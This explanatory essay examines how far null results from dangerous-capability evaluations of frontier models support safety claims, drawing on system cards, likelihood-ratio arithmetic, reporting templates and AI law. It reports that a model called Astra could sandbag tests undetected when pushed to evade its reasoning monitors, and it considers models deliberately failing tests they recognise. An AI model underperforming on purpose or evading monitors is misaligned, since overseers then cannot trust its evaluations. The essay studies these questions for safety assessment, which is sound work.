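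The template also treats each claim as true or false, and suggests that later work attach probabilities. If the four assumptions in the table were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. The other 34% is the probability that the null result doesn't support the conclusion, not the probability that the model is dangerous.

Even researchers who use inability arguments don't expect them to work indefinitely. *Safety Cases* rates these arguments as potentially strong and says developers can make them now. But it expects them to stop working before AI systems can automate half of all cognitive work in a major economy, because such systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar prediction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument but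 doesn't claim it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines High and Critical capability levels. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released.

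This wording places the burden of proof on the claim that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra met the definition, but it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent to catch risky actions.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned Astra the Critical level based on successful test results. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks. Because the model might have remembered those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

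Astra also broke into a well-defended browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the browser attack first worked after 29 hours, on a version without some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. An evaluation that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This null result is weak evidence compared with Astra's successes. A model that fails seven independent trials could still have a success rate of 35%, and a genuine success on another hardened target refutes the claim that the model can't attack any hardened target.

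### "Not reached"

For biology, the same system card treats Astra as High but not Critical, and the two verdicts rest on different standards of proof.

A model rated High could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests, but it passed the one on practical laboratory knowledge only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly, or 63%, which was below the 80% threshold. Its score rose to 90% when OpenAI added the 16 questions that it refused or deliberately didn't answer in full. Counting these as correct protects against null results that come from refusals.

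Critical means that a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical, because the model missed the threshold on all four tests:

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
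| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear next in a bacterial virus and its host (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Here the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that Astra has the capability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a result below the threshold doesn't show that the model's real ability is below it. To conclude that it is, one must also assume that OpenAI's elicitation came close to the model's limit and that an expert couldn't create the threat with a model that lacks these skills.

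There is some evidence for the first assumption. On three of the tests, OpenAI also ran a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and its scores were close to the ordinary version's, so refusals probably don't explain the results. The thresholds are less well supported: OpenAI calls three of them difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. Astra also scored well above the simple baseline of 0.288 on the virus-shell test, and would have passed if OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.6.

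OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. If those monitors found nothing during the biology tests, that would therefore be weak evidence that Astra hadn't held back. The finding doesn't show that Astra did hold back on those tests, since nobody told it to.

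A developer can report a threshold as "not reached" even when the model scores high. Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems (78%) from OpenAI's research, and OpenAI places this result below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. With so few problems, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 63% to 88%, so the test could rule out that Astra meets the threshold only if the threshold were above 88%.

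Anthropic often argues by comparison instead. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 make similar comparisons with stronger or equally strong models.

Showing that a new model is weaker than one already released takes less evidence than proving it can't do a dangerous task. If Anthropic was right to release the stronger model, a weaker one with the same safeguards should usually be acceptable too. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

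The argument also can't justify releasing a new strongest model. In September, Anthropic released its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1's safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a null result for it may show that the safeguards work rather than that the model lacks the ability.

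In all these cases, the developer chooses the tests and interprets the results. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators also read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Charles Haddon-Cave had proposed something similar after investigating the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, because people who write safety cases tend to overlook what could go wrong.

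### How strong does the evidence have to be?

The strength of evidence a developer needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. By Kaur's formula, a null result justifies a release only if its likelihood ratio is at most $1/(L \times O)$, where $L$ is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and $O$ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. The formula follows because releasing has no greater expected loss than delaying if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most $1/L$ after the test. Dividing $1/L$ by the prior odds gives the required ratio.

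Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model could help with a serious attack, and that a wrong release would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the null result if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model isn't, must be at most $1/(1000 \times 0.25)$, or 0.004. If one failed campaign by an expert has a ratio of 0.11, two independent failures aren't enough (0.012), but three are (0.0014). With a fixed set of prompts, the developer would need about 1,100 trials without a success to distinguish a 1% success rate from 0.5% at the same threshold, and about 110,000 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

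Now suppose a capable model would have a 5% chance of recognising the tests and failing them all on purpose. The ratio can't fall below 0.05, so no number of trials will justify the release. The developer needs another kind of evidence, or safeguards that make a wrong release less harmful. At the same prior odds, these tests could justify a release only if a wrong one would be at most 80 times as bad as a delay.

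The formula also explains why "cannot rule out" can be enough to act on. In August, OpenAI was deciding whether to add security controls, and adding them costs much less than abandoning a model. If leaving out a necessary control is 1,000 times as bad as adding an unnecessary one, a developer should add the control if the probability that it's needed is above about 0.1%.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* deliberately avoids numerical risk thresholds, because connecting them to test scores would suggest more precision than anyone has. This concern is fair, since both $L$ and $O$ are guesses, and a tenfold change in either changes the required ratio tenfold. But a developer who releases a model after a null result has already made some judgement about both, and others can challenge that judgement more easily if the developer writes it down.

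### What developers leave out of their reports

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, which a developer would fill in for each model and each type of harm. They cover:

- the threat, the elicitation procedure, and what counts as one trial
- the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, how often evaluators repeated each prompt, and how strongly results on related prompts are correlated
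- the upper bound on the harm rate, with and without a correction for related prompts
- the smallest difference the test was meant to detect, fixed in advance, and its chance of detecting it
- the loss ratio and prior odds, and the strength of evidence they require
- how often the procedure succeeds on capable and on acceptable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio
- how far the test prompts are from real use, and how the results change with rewording or new kinds of attack
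- the strongest claim the result supports

In the last entry, the developer should state whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out and, if so, name the other evidence it relies on.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts. Readers can calculate the 35% bound from Irregular's seven failed challenges only because OpenAI gives the number. OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a bound.

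Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data the template asks for. This is true of the counts but doubtful for the success rates on capable and acceptable models, because evaluators would have to run the whole procedure on both kinds of model to measure them. In a list of limitations, Kaur says the rate on acceptable models is especially hard to estimate.

### Do laws ask for more than tests can show?

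Seth and Sankarapu argue that recent laws presume a kind of evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. For each of 21 laws and other governance documents, they compare the model access needed to check the relevant safety claims with the access outside evaluators usually have. They call the difference the "audit gap".

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but, as Seth and Sankarapu read it, doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation has to be or how to check it. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they think better access for outside evaluators could close the gap there.

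Seth and Sankarapu rate California's SB 53 as worse, because checking its claims about catastrophic capabilities would require access that few outside evaluators have. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. By their account, SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but replaced the outside checks with disclosure and incident reporting.

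A developer can comply with these laws without closing the gap. Seth and Sankarapu accept that documents and self-assessment may satisfy a law even if nobody outside the company can check the underlying claim. They are therefore more concerned that people may mistake compliance for proof than that the laws demand the impossible. They also acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 documents, including Article 55 and SB 53, against the original texts.

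They accept behavioural tests for some narrower claims, including limits on bias, robustness to specified problems, and the presence of a capability. They consider such tests insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. Their table of claim types has no row for the *absence* of a capability, which is the claim an inability argument depends on. Their main objection, that a model can hide what the test is meant to detect, applies to capabilities only to the extent that the model might be sandbagging.

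Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model, such as results from probes and from experiments that alter its activations. Their example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Such evidence could show that a safeguard is present and how it works, but not that the model would be unable to help if someone removed the safeguard.

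### When a null result expires

A null result applies to one model with the tools and budget that evaluators gave it. *Safety Cases* therefore ties approval to a "deployment window". Extending the window requires a new assessment, and auditors can revoke approval early if new evidence undermines it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* similarly describes a safety case as a document that stays in use until the system is retired.

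Low scores can go out of date quickly. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the like-for-like comparison. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems between those dates, but by its counts they affected only 19 of the original 50. Even with credit for all 19, the best model of 2025 would have scored below 50%.

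The old scores may still be accurate for the old models. They just stopped describing what the best AI systems could do.

A new model such as Astra needs its own tests, but its success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that older models were more capable than they seemed. Better use of an old model can show this, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed the harness settings. Such a rise can undermine the safety case for a model already in use, even though its weights haven't changed.

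Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers who schedule tests by training compute can miss improvements from better algorithms and tools, which raise capabilities without any extra training compute. *Safety Cases* recommends a margin of safety, which evaluators can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even the easy versions, a modest improvement in tools is unlikely to make it dangerous, but if it fails only the final step, the null result could stop holding with the next scaffold.

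A developer should retest a model, or at least review the safety case, when:

- further training or learning from users changes the model
- new tools, larger budgets or better elicitation clearly improve its performance on comparable harmless tasks
- users gain more access, for example through fine-tuning or weaker safeguards, or someone steals the weights
- attackers start using a method that the tests didn't cover
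- someone finds a fault in the test
- the deployment window ends, even if nothing else has changed

The retest may need new questions. OpenAI retired two of its older cybersecurity tests because models were scoring near the maximum, and a test that every new model passes can't show which is more dangerous.

If a retest finds a dangerous ability, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, so the margin of safety at release has to be large enough to cover improvements in attackers' tools for as long as the model is worth using.
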